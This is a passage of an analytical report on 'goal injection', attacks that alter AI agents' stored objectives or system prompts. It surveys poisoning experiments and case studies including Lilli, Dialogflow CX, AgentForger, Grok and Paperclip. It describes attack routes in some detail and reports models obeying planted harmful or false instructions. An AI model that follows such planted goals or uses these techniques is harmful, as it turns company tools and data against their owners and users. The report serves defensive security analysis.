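The MITRE ATLAS entry "Modify AI Agent Configuration" is the closest match to goal injection. MITRE added it in September 2025 and grades it "Demonstrated", one step below the "Realized" grade it gives "Deploy AI Agent". The entry is broader than goal injection because it also covers changes to tools and security controls. It is also narrower in one way, because its definition refers to configuration files, while many products keep goals in a database. MITRE's separate entry on stolen session cookies, added in June 2026, fits those products better. It describes attackers using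 a session cookie, the token that keeps a browser logged in, to open an agent's control panel and manipulate the agent's configuration.

OWASP's "Agent Goal Hijack" names an outcome that several attacks can produce. Sotiropoulos, in slides marked "Release Candidate", explains it as what happens "when an agent gets steered toward someone else's objectives", which includes changing its goal through an administrative interface. But the slides' short definition refers to attackers who manipulate an agent's "natural-language input", and the explanation describes them hiding new goals in PDFs, emails, retrieved content or the output of other agents. The example is EchoLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made Microsoft's Copilot send out private data. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which announced the finished list, uses the same example.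 A source that reports an "agent goal hijack" without describing the route is therefore more likely to mean prompt injection than an edit in a dashboard.

Guo and Cai's term "system prompt poisoning" is more specific about the target, but it fits less well when the attacker adds a task to a queue without changing the system prompt.

These overlaps make it hard to say how common goal injection is. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications, for the third year in a row, despite relatively few recorded incidents. The ranking reflects how much the risk worries people, so it can't be read as a count of incidents. Goal injection would be even harder to count because advisories may describe it only in older web-security terms.

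### Is this just broken access control?

Broken access control is the general term for software that lets people read or change things they shouldn't. A security engineer could fairly object that goal injection is one more example and doesn't need its own name. The same permission check would be missing if the field held a delivery address instead of an agent's goal, and web developers already know how to add it. A new name could even do harm if it led a company to buy a filter for suspicious prompts when it needed to fix the permissions on its settings page.

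The stored text acts as a program for an agent with privileged access. Changing a delivery address may get an attacker one parcel, but changing an agent's goal lets them use its tools and credentials without working out the steps, because the model does that. A settings page can reject a postcode with the wrong number of characters, but it can't easily screen out harmful goals.

That reply is good, but it doesn't establish a new kind of flaw. Software has long stored instructions that run later with someone else's permissions, such as scheduled scripts and spreadsheet macros, and security teams already know that permission to edit a script is more dangerous than permission to edit a comment. The comparison with a program is also inexact, because a model may misread the attacker's goal or refuse it, whereas a script carries out the same commands each time. MITRE similarly says that when attackers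 deploy their own agents, the agent's freedom to decide how to proceed is also "a loss of control for the adversary".

The age of a problem doesn't determine whether it needs its own name. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agent hijacking through malicious data as the latest form of an "age-old" problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Prompt injection still needs its own name, because a developer can set up logins and permissions correctly and remain exposed to it. The case for naming goal injection separately is weaker, because logins and permissions are the main fix for it.

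The objection seems right that the cause is broken access control, or sometimes a stolen account. Describing goal injection separately is still useful for judging severity, which depends on what the agent can do with its tools. A flaw that lets a user edit a text field without permission is more serious when the field holds the goal of an agent that pays refunds, because the user can then redirect the payments. A severity score based only on the field would leave this out.

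## Do models follow an objective planted in their standing instructions?

The refund desk calculation assumed that the orchestrator would obey its altered goal on 90% of tickets. Experiments on older models make that figure plausible when the new goal is not obviously harmful. Models refuse plainly criminal goals much more often, but this depends on their training. No published experiment appears to have changed a current agent's goal through an administrative interface and measured how often the agent obeyed, so the evidence has to come from related tests.

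### Li, Guo and Cai's experiments

The closest study of altered system prompts is *System Prompt Poisoning*, by Li, Guo and Cai. Their attacker can change the system prompt of an unmodified model, but doesn't control or know in advance what users will type, and doesn't know which company's model the application uses. Someone who edits a saved goal is in much the same position, because they have to write it before users' messages arrive.

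Li and colleagues tried three poisoning strategies. "Brute-force" poisoning adds an instruction that contradicts the task, such as an order to lower every score when the task is to rate the emotion in a sentence. "Adaptive in-context" poisoning adds worked examples with wrong answers for the model to imitate. "Adaptive chain-of-thought" poisoning adds faulty reasoning to those examples, such as treating the digits after a decimal point as a whole number, which makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. A helper model can write all three, and it took about two seconds to write a contradictory instruction and more than five minutes to write a set of faulty reasoning.

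Li and colleagues tested the models on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, and on the programming tasks in HumanEval. They either put the instructions in a separate system prompt or merged them into the ordinary text, and sent each request either independently or as part of a continuing conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a separate system prompt and independent requests. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

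| Model | Task | Original prompt | Contradictory instruction | Wrong examples | Faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | MATH | 93.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| | HumanEval | 95.7 | 8.5 | 15.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | MATH | 91.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| | HumanEval | 97.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | MATH | 89.6 | 25.2 | 39.4 | 41.0 |
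| | HumanEval | 89.0 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | MATH | 76.4 | 37.4 | 40.6 | 39.2 |
| | HumanEval | 90.2 | 16.5 | 25.0 | 23.2 |

With reasoning on, Gemini went from 466 correct answers on MATH to 4. These scores also give a rough estimate of obedience. Suppose a model obeys the contradictory instruction on a share p of the problems and gets those wrong, while it answers the rest as well as before. Then

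accuracy after = (1 − p) × accuracy before.

On MATH, p is 99% for Gemini with reasoning, 97% for GPT-5 mini, 72% for Gemini without reasoning and 51% for GPT-4o mini. These estimates are too high if the added text sometimes just confused the model.

The effect lasted in conversations of up to 500 turns, where the reasoning models mostly stayed below 15% accuracy on MATH and the others recovered slightly. Neither correct examples in the user's message nor a request to think step by step restored Gemini's accuracy. When Li and colleagues repeated the original system prompt in every user message, with an order to follow it strictly, accuracy stayed near zero. They conclude that models ignore this reminder because they rank the system prompt above the user.

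The system label can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's accuracy on MATH still fell from 93.8% to 0.4% when they merged the poisoned instructions into the ordinary text without the label. A model may simply obey an order to answer wrongly wherever the order appears, if it has no instruction to distrust it.

The models in the table are old (GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, the others from 2025), but it isn't obvious that newer ones would obey less. Li and colleagues found that the even older GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted better, perhaps because it follows instructions less closely. In some continuing conversations its MATH score rose, in one case from 21.2% to 26.0%. But part of the contrast arises because the paper gives GPT-3.5's losses in percentage points and the other models' as proportions. With independent requests, the contradictory instruction cut GPT-3.5's MATH score from 25.8% to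 12.2%, a loss of 53%, about the same as GPT-4o mini's.

The models in these tests had no tools and took no actions, and the instructions did not ask for anything dangerous. A teacher writing a multiple-choice quiz might want wrong answers, so it is debatable whether a model that supplies them has failed.

### What the definition leaves out

Under Li, Guo and Cai's definition, a prompt is poisoned if it changes the answer to at least one input, so authorised edits such as Nowicki's routing rule also count. If the shop's manager raises the refund limit from £50 to £60 before Christmas, that edit counts as poisoning because the orchestrator now pays a valid £55 claim that it would previously have passed to the supervisor.

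Requiring the change to do harm would not fix the definition. Managers also make bad decisions that cost money, and an attacker's change may do no harm on most inputs. In the refund desk example, most of the 54 extra payments went to honest customers.

The definition leaves out authority. A change to the goal is unauthorised when the person who saved it is not someone the owner allows to make that particular change. The definition's f(s, x), the model's answer, depends only on the system prompt s and the user's message x, so nobody can tell from the model's answers whether the change was authorised. Determining that requires a record of who saved the text and a rule about who may do so.

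### Overtly harmful objectives

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on its tests of the model, Anthropic reported that early snapshots (versions saved during training) often complied with harmful system prompts, even in extreme cases. In simulated environments, snapshots prompted to act as a shopping assistant for illegal goods ordered fentanyl and stolen identity information. Another prompt made Claude the assistant in a medical advice app that sold sham products. Early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the finished model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

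Anthropic had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several kinds of changes to the training. Afterwards the model very rarely complied with such prompts. When it did, the tester had usually also written the beginning of the model's replies, which an attacker who can edit only a saved goal may be unable to do. The early snapshots normally had a strong aversion to harmful uses, but the system prompt overrode it. So training a model to refuse dangerous requests from users is not enough to make it refuse the same requests from its operator.

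*Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of work on system-level instructions, describes some studies that use these instructions as a defence and others in which a jailbreak required "nothing more than a specific system prompt".

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports less reassuring results than those for the finished Opus 4. It examines cases in which an agent's own software gives outside text a higher rank than it started with. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, refused to start a program with an obvious backdoor when the request came from a file, but started it when the same request came as a user's message. Across six coding agents, such attacks succeeded 97.3% of the time on average once the text had reached the user level. The average was 80.3% for text aimed at a system prompt, but that figure is per attempt, so the two aren't directly comparable. He and colleagues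 also reproduced the problem with saved goals and scheduled tasks.

That study is the closest test of whether a higher rank makes a current agent do something it would otherwise refuse, though nobody in it broke into an administrative interface and most of the evidence concerns the user's rank, not the owner's. The results may differ from Opus 4's partly because coding agents routinely start programs, while no legitimate business needs an assistant that buys fentanyl.

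### Objectives that look like ordinary business

Wording alone changes how often models comply. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) tested models on 30 harmful scenarios, each in a "raw" form and a "laundered" form that reframed the harm in operational language, with three trials of each. A judge model counted an answer as compliance if the tested model performed the harmful action or gave detailed instructions for it, and counted partial or unclear answers as non-compliance.

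When the models received the requests directly, the GPT model's count rose from 39 of 90 to 58, Claude's from 16 to 23, Gemini's from 8 to 21 and DeepSeek's from 32 to 45. The combined rate rose from 26% to 41%. With 30 scenarios, each model's figure is uncertain, but all four rose. The comparison tests the effect of wording, so it doesn't measure how much an owner's rank would add.

Gong and colleagues found something similar in prompt injection. They tested instructions to abandon the task and instructions to answer normally but include one harmful or false detail, such as the wrong starting time in a workshop announcement. The attacker had three attempts at each task. On language tasks, the false-detail attacks succeeded more often than the standard attacks against all seven models, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection,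 they succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the standard attacks. These instructions came from untrusted content and had no authority, so models would presumably resist a similar small change in the owner's goal even less.

A model can also become more resistant to indirect prompt injection while becoming more willing to follow its operator's instructions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. But when it judged the harm to be low, it followed system-prompt instructions to assert things it knew to be false more often than recent Claude models did. It also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. It refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at about the same rates as recent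 Claude models.

The card also reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service helped the model handle harmful requests better. An intruder who deleted those instructions would probably undo that improvement without adding any instruction the model could refuse.

A planted objective can also apply to only a few inputs, which makes it harder to notice. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) considers the case of people who download ready-made system prompts from public marketplaces. Pham and Le used an automated search to find prompts that would make a model answer one chosen question wrongly and other questions normally. They scored answers out of 100 by how many words they shared with the correct answer. On Llama 2 13B, the prompt they found scored 32.7 on 100 new rewordings of the chosen question, compared with 96.5 for a hand-written prompt. On 1,000 unrelated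 questions, it scored 66.8, compared with 85.0 for the hand-written prompt.

The attack was therefore selective, but it did visible damage elsewhere. The models Pham and Le tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are also old. An agent with a well-defined job may be easier to misdirect selectively, because an attacker can write a plain exception for one customer or supplier, much as an owner would.

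### Does hierarchy training increase obedience?

Developers train models to follow the system prompt so that instructions from a user or in an email can't override it. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset for this training. In one exercise, the system message gives the model a secret PIN and forbids it to reveal the number. Another model then asks for a dummy PIN to use in testing, but words this harmless request so that it sounds forbidden. The model being trained should accept the rule, recognise that the request doesn't conflict with it, and answer.

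*IH-Benchmark* (2026) measured how well models keep to the ranking. Twelve models followed the system's instruction over the user's request 85.8% of the time when the user openly challenged the rule, and 83.1% when the request conflicted with it only indirectly. They put the user's task ahead of conflicting tool output less often, 67.7% to 71.6% of the time depending on the wording. In scenarios about disparaging a brand, a subject on which a company might really set rules, a judge found no violation in 94.7% of answers across 32 model configurations.

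These figures suggest that a model would usually follow a planted objective over a customer's conflicting request. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* argues that a sufficiently strong system prompt should stop many attacks by users, provided the model respects the instruction hierarchy. In such a model, users would also struggle to override an objective that an attacker had planted in the system prompt.

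Hierarchy training could plausibly make models more likely to follow altered goals, but these studies don't isolate its effect. A test that did would give the same altered goal to one model before and after the training. He et al. point out that ordinary training data already lead models to trust system instructions, because their conversations nearly always show a model following its system prompt. Ranking the operator above the user also doesn't require a model to obey the operator in everything. The finished Opus 4 refused most of the harmful system prompts that its early snapshots had followed.

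### What refusal can contribute

A model sees the same instruction whether an intruder or the manager set a £500 limit, so one that refused to apply the intruder's limit on half the tickets would also disrupt half of them when the limit was the manager's. Developers can aim for near-total refusal only where honest owners would never save such a goal, as with sham medicines. Refusal in those cases limits what an attacker can do with a stolen dashboard password, even after every access check has failed.

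Li and colleagues suggest training models to detect contradictions between the system prompt and the user's request, refuse to answer, and alert the developer. This should catch an instruction to give wrong answers to mathematics questions, since the user wants the right answer. It would miss the raised refund limit, because the customer wants £480 and the altered goal allows it. It would also produce many false alarms at a refund desk, where customers often ask for things the shop's genuine policy forbids.

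Even rare objections could be useful if they reach a person. If the orchestrator questioned the new limit on 1% of the desk's 400 daily tickets, the manager would receive about four messages on the first day. But a program may treat a refusal as an ordinary error and try again. Suppose the model refuses 90% of the time and the program makes up to five attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one goes through is

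1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

So a 90% refusal rate would block only 59% of these payments. A £50 ceiling in the refund tool would reject all five attempts.

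## What have cases in company assistants and agent builders shown?

The experiments above began with the altered prompt already in place. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 concern how someone could alter the prompt in products that companies were using. In three of them, security companies found a way in and reported it, and there is no sign that anyone used it to do harm. In the fourth, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and the public saw the result.

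### Lilli: prompts within reach of a search function

Lilli is the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, built for its more than 43,000 employees to search the firm's research and analyse documents. In *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, describes how its AI agent attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026. The agent had no login, but it found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where Lilli's software accepted requests, and 22 of them required no authentication.

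One of the 22 wrote users' searches to a database. Each request contained field names and values. Lilli's code kept the values separate from the database command, which is the standard protection against SQL injection, but it copied the field names straight into the command, so anyone sending a request could add to the command through the names they chose. Error messages that repeated the names revealed the flaw, and in 15 more attempts the agent learned enough about the command to retrieve live data. CodeWall claims that it had full read and write access to the production database within two hours. Paul Price, its founder, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of tokens.

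According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, which determined how the assistant answered, what it cited and what it refused. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. CodeWall doesn't report changing any, so the consequences it lists, such as skewed financial advice or confidential details worked into answers, are hypothetical.

Later accounts often state the finding more definitely than CodeWall did. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), for example, refers to "95 writable system prompts". CodeWall lists 95 "configs" across 12 model types among the things the agent found beyond the database flaw. That entry covers both system prompts and model configurations, so some of the 95 may be technical settings. The claim that the prompts were writable comes in a separate passage, and CodeWall never states that all 95 could be rewritten. CodeWall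 also implies that the search function's database permissions extended to the prompts, but has published nothing that would let an outsider check this.

CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. By CodeWall's account, McKinsey closed all the unauthenticated endpoints the next day and took the public documentation down. CodeWall published its post on 9 March. Two days later, in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed "a vulnerability" and said it had fixed it within hours. It also said that an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm had found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey didn't mention prompts in the statement, so it neither confirmed nor denied that an intruder could have rewritten them.

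The security analyst Edward Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that McKinsey's statement and CodeWall's headline figures of 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files could both be true, though they seem to conflict. CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what its investigators found had been accessed. It is unclear whether the agent retrieved those records or only counted them, and CodeWall published no screenshots, file hashes or working demonstration. Kiledjian also finds two hours surprisingly fast, because an attacker who can't see the database's answers directly usually has to extract data a little at a time, although detailed error messages may have helped.

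Kiledjian still thinks the vulnerability was probably real and serious, and McKinsey's confirmation supports that. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before the two sides agreed on a publication date. This is only Price's account, but if it is accurate, McKinsey had a chance to correct obvious errors. Even so, a firm might let a disputed number stand to avoid an argument.

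CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, since it depends on whether the company logs database changes and keeps versions of its settings. A write directly to the database could well be missing from a dashboard's version history, because it bypassed the dashboard, but still appear in the database's own audit log. Nobody outside McKinsey knows which logs Lilli had.

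D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that the case was an ordinary software failure that reached an AI system. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model if the surrounding software will feed it altered instructions. That seems right, since the missing checks were authentication on the endpoint and a separation between field names and database commands, and web developers have known about both for decades. The Lilli flaw is best described as a way to inject a goal by bypassing the administrative interface. CodeWall found it, and there are no reports of anyone using it.

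### Dialogflow CX: permission to edit one agent

An attacker needed no account to exploit Lilli, but exploiting the flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that Varonis named Rogue Agent required permission to edit the playbooks of at least one agent. The Hacker News concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account. This case is about how much that one permission allowed.

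An agent's goal is part of its playbook and, according to Google Cloud's *Playbooks*, goes "verbatim" into the model's prompt. Google Cloud's developer reference shows that the playbook also has a field for a code block. So anyone who could update a playbook could change both the agent's goal and the code it ran.

Varonis's attack used Code Blocks, which are pieces of Python code that developers add to a playbook, for instance to check what a customer has typed. Google ran this code in an environment that its customers couldn't inspect, and all the agents in a project that used Code Blocks shared it. Varonis found that a code block could overwrite the file that handled every code block before running it. Once Varonis had replaced that file from a single agent, its version ran whenever any of the others used a code block. The replacement file could read the whole conversation, send it to an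 outside server, and make the agent reply with any text Varonis chose, such as a request to log in again. Varonis tested this only in its own Google Cloud project.

In this demonstration, the attacker planted code rather than a goal. The false login request didn't come from the model, although a customer would have thought it did. The stored goals didn't change, so an owner who compared them with approved copies would have found no difference. The attacker could also restore the original code block, which made the console look normal while the replaced file kept running.

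Someone with the same permission could have rewritten a goal instead, but only for an agent they were allowed to edit. The code was more useful to an attacker because it spread to other agents through a shared environment. Only agents with Code Blocks used that environment, so Varonis slightly overstates the reach when it writes that an attacker could take control of every agent in the project.

Google's permission check worked as designed and confirmed that the user could edit that agent. But Google had not isolated the agents from one another, or separated permission to edit an agent's text from permission to run code alongside other people's agents. A company might reasonably let a junior copywriter adjust a chatbot's instructions without realising that the same permission gave access to customers' conversations with several other chatbots.

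Varonis also found that the environment could contact any internet address, even when the customer had set up a security perimeter to keep data from leaving. It could obtain credentials for one of Google's own service accounts, though that account had few privileges.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June, and Varonis published its findings on 7 July. The missing authorisation check on playbook imports, which Google patched in March 2026, was a different flaw. Varonis knows of no attack that used Rogue Agent before the fix, and according to The Hacker News, Google says the same. This is less reassuring than for most products, because Google's logs did not record the overwritten file. They did record playbook updates, so a customer could still look for updates by unusual users or at odd hours.

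### AgentForger: an agent built from a link

While Varonis changed how existing agents behaved, Zenity Labs found a way to create a new agent in someone else's account, with a goal chosen by the attacker. The flaw was in the agent builder for ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which can use a company's email, chat and file storage and can run on a schedule. Users normally create an agent by describing it in a conversation with the builder, which uses a model to write the configuration. They then connect apps, decide which actions need approval, test the agent and publish it.

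Zenity Labs discovered that a link to the builder's page could contain the user's opening message, which the page sent as soon as it loaded. An attacker could therefore put complete instructions for building an agent into a genuine ChatGPT link and email it to an employee. The employee only had to click the link, provided they were logged in, had access to Workspace Agents, and had already connected at least one app, such as Outlook or Slack. No new consent screen appeared because they had authorised the app when they connected it.

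In Zenity's demonstration, the builder created the agent, attached the connected apps, changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask", and published the agent. It also set up twelve hourly schedules, spaced five minutes apart, so that the agent would run 288 times a day. The agent started work before its first scheduled run, because the builder's preview mode ran it on the employee's real accounts.

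On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out their instructions and emailed back the results. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes how the agent followed a series of these instructions to map the organisation's people and projects, find a board presentation and a file of employees' pay, and retrieve a password from Slack. The agent also sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name with a link to a fake login page. Zenity tested a request for a $242,500 wire transfer, but only as a lure, and no money moved. These were all Zenity's own tests, and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no detected abuse.

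#### A forged request and an injected prompt

Zenity classifies AgentForger as cross-site request forgery, and the first half of the attack fits that label well. The employee's browser sent OpenAI's servers a request to build an agent. The request passed authentication and authorisation because the employee was logged in and allowed to build agents, but the page never checked whether the employee meant to send it.

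The link to the builder contained a paragraph of ordinary English, which a model turned into settings, whereas the request in a traditional forgery contains the exact settings, such as a new email address for an account. The attack was therefore also a direct prompt injection, since the attacker's text arrived as a user's message.

The attack depended on two design choices, which Zenity names as the root causes. The page submitted the text automatically instead of leaving it in the message box for the employee to read and send. The builder could also change approval settings. Without that ability, the link would still have produced an agent, but the agent would have needed approval before sending any email.

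It's less clear that the builder's model made a mistake. The text had user-level authority, so following it was consistent with the instruction hierarchy. A more cautious model might have objected to the content, since few honest employees want an agent that acts without approval and sends unredacted results to an outside address. But someone automating their own reports might ask for something similar, and a builder that objected to such requests would annoy legitimate users.

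The end result meets the definition of goal injection more fully than anything in the Lilli or Dialogflow cases. According to Zenity, the builder wrote both the new agent's system instructions and its scheduled task, so both contained an objective the owner had never approved. The agent's standing instructions told it to carry out emails from one particular address. This gave the attacker's later emails an authority they would otherwise have lacked, and a model could obey every one of them without violating OpenAI's ranking.

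Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* describes an earlier, related flaw in ChatGPT, in which links opened an ordinary chat and automatically sent a question. Tenable called this prompt injection, while Zenity called AgentForger request forgery, even though both began with a page that submitted text from a link. Someone searching security reports for only one of these labels would miss the other flaw. The consequences differed much more than the mechanism, because the agent builder could turn the text into an agent that kept running after the employee closed the page.

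Zenity reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the message. That closes this route, but it wouldn't by itself stop the builder from switching off approvals if an attacker got text into the conversation another way.

On paper, administrators could have seen the forged agent, although SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* calls it completely invisible to the victim's organisation. OpenAI's security overview, which predates the report by about five weeks, says that administrators can see which agents exist in their workspace, as well as logs of every change. The employee might well have noticed nothing, but an administrator who checked the list could have found an agent called "TASK Mail Operator", the name the builder gave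 it in Zenity's test, and questioned why it ran every five minutes.

### Grok: a change the public could see

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with comments about South African racial politics. Newsday (2025) reports that it did this in exchanges about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok's reply discussed claims of "white genocide".

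xAI published an explanation late the next day, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that answers posts on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies. By then the unwanted replies appeared to have stopped, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change.

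xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes. The company has not explained how, named the person or published the altered text. Engineers may have been able to save new prompts directly because the system did not enforce the review, or someone may have used emergency access, and these problems would need different fixes. xAI is also the only source for the claim that the change was unauthorised, and it had an obvious interest in saying so.

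Newsday attributes the change to an employee, and xAI's promise to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review also suggests this. But the phrase "rogue employee" comes from a reply by Grok itself, quoted by VentureBeat. Grok had no information about who had edited its prompt, and its reply probably elaborated on what users and news reports were already saying, so it is not evidence.

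It was also the second such episode in about three months. In February, Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said then that an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. If both of xAI's explanations are accurate, the company knew in February that one person could change the prompt alone and had not reliably prevented it by May.

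The Grok case is the only one of the four in which altered instructions are known to have affected the public, and the model clearly followed them. But the bot's job was to write replies, so the case doesn't show how an agent with access to payments or files would have behaved. The change was unusually easy to spot. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, concluded that someone had written the answer into Grok's instructions, and suspected that a mistake had made it appear far more often than intended. An instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa might have lasted for weeks.

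#### What became of the promised controls

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to respond around the clock when Grok gave bad answers that automated systems had missed.

In July 2025, within two months of xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some containing Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an update to code that the bot depended on. By that account, nobody had edited the prompt without authorization, so this wasn't a second case of goal injection. xAI also attributed the behaviour partly to a sentence telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people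 who are politically correct, but the software developer Simon Willison found that this sentence had never appeared in the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand and recommended automating the updates.

Later evidence on whether xAI publishes its prompts is mixed. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the prompts for several Grok products. In April 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped releasing its prompts regularly by then or Willison did not count what it released. For detecting tampering, it matters more whether the published text is the text Grok actually loads. If the public version is copied by hand, an intruder could change the running prompt and leave the public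 version unchanged.

Outsiders have even less evidence for judging the other two promises. Requiring review of every prompt change would address the May incident most directly, but only someone with access to xAI's systems could confirm that the software enforces this requirement.

### Common features and frequency

| Case | Did anyone's stored instructions change? | Main evidence | Time to fix |
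|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli | None reported | CodeWall's account; McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability | One day from CodeWall's email |
| Dialogflow CX | No, Varonis planted code | Varonis's demonstration in its own project | About seven months from the report |
| AgentForger | Yes, in a new agent made for the test | Zenity's demonstration | Four days from the report |
| Grok | Yes, in a public product | xAI's statement and the replies themselves | About a day from the change |

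In each case, the owner of an AI system had too lightly guarded something that gave control over how the system behaved. McKinsey left a search function open, apparently without considering that the database behind it also held Lilli's prompts. Google treated permission to run code in a shared environment as permission to edit a playbook. OpenAI let a link start a conversation that could switch off approvals. At xAI, one person could apparently change what a bot told the public. Paperclip's poorly guarded import function was a similar weakness.

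The attacker did not have to persuade a model to disobey its owner in any of the four cases. The builder in AgentForger comes closest to an exception, but the text it received carried the employee's authority. These cases therefore support the view that goal injection is mainly a failure of access control. They are poor evidence about how often a model would resist, because nobody reported testing which of a range of objectives a model would refuse.

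The four cases also can't show how common such attacks are. Security companies found three of them, and such companies get good publicity from a dramatic finding about a famous name. CodeWall's agent suggested McKinsey as a target partly because the firm had a public policy on reporting flaws. None of the three companies has reported how many similar systems it examined without finding anything, so a rate can't be calculated from their findings.

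The cases that become public are probably unrepresentative in other ways. People noticed the change to Grok because it was blatant, whereas a refund limit with an extra zero could go unnoticed or look like a manager's mistake. A company that discovers an altered prompt in an internal assistant may restore the old one and tell nobody. Even a careful count of published flaws would miss some. For example, The Hacker News notes that Rogue Agent never received a CVE number, the identifier used in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

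## How can one write redirect a whole team of agents?

When agents assign work to one another, an attacker may need to change only one record to affect all of them. This happened on a small scale at the refund desk, where the payments agent followed the altered limit without loading it. Paperclip, the open-source program for managing teams of agents, uses the same arrangement for whole organisations. Security researchers have published at least seven flaws in it, making it the best-documented case of weak access control over a team of agents.

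### How a Paperclip company works

Paperclip describes its product as orchestration for "zero-human companies". The user writes a goal for the company, such as building the leading note-taking app, and "hires" agents to fill an organisation chart, with a chief executive agent at the top and managers and workers below it. The agents can be Claude, Codex, a simple script or almost anything else that can receive a signal to start. The user acts as the board of directors, approves hires and strategy, and can pause any agent.

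Goals pass down this chart. In Paperclip's example, the company's mission is to earn $2 million a year from the app, a project's goal is to ship collaboration features, an agent's goal is to make documents update in real time, and a task is to write one piece of code for that. Each task includes the goals above it so the agent can see why it is doing the work. According to Paperclip's *Goal Commands*, if a task has no goal of its own, the server uses the project's goal, or the company's default goal if the project has none either.

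The agents mostly work without anyone prompting them. Paperclip lists several things that wake an agent, including a timer, a newly assigned task, a new comment on an open task and a manual start. One agent can therefore set another to work by giving it a task.

Two other features matter for the flaws. A user can import a company as a bundle of files that defines its agents and their settings. Each agent also has an adapter, which connects it to the program that does its work. One built-in adapter runs a command on the Paperclip server. This is deliberate, but Layani points out that anyone who can add an agent with this adapter and wake it can run code with the server's privileges.

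### The published flaws

#### An import route with weaker rules

The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-41679, scored 10 out of 10 for severity. It affected Paperclip's multi-user mode, in which people log in. By default, anyone who could reach the server could create an account without an invitation or a verified email address. The new user could then request a long-lasting "board" key for Paperclip's command-line tool and approve their own request, because the software didn't require someone else's approval.

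Only administrators of the whole installation could create a company directly, but anyone with a board key could import one. Layani concludes that the developers had treated an import as moving data, even though it installed something that could run. Since the fix, only those administrators can import a new company, and importing into an existing one requires access to it.

GCVE's *GHSA-68QG-G8MG-6PR7* (2026), a copy of the original advisory in a public vulnerability database, puts more blame on the accounts. It argues that the "real problem" was that a stranger could become a permanent board user and then just wait for the next missing check. It recommends closing registration by default, verifying email addresses and forbidding people to approve their own keys. According to Layani, Paperclip kept open registration because new users depend on it.

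#### Keys for other companies' agents

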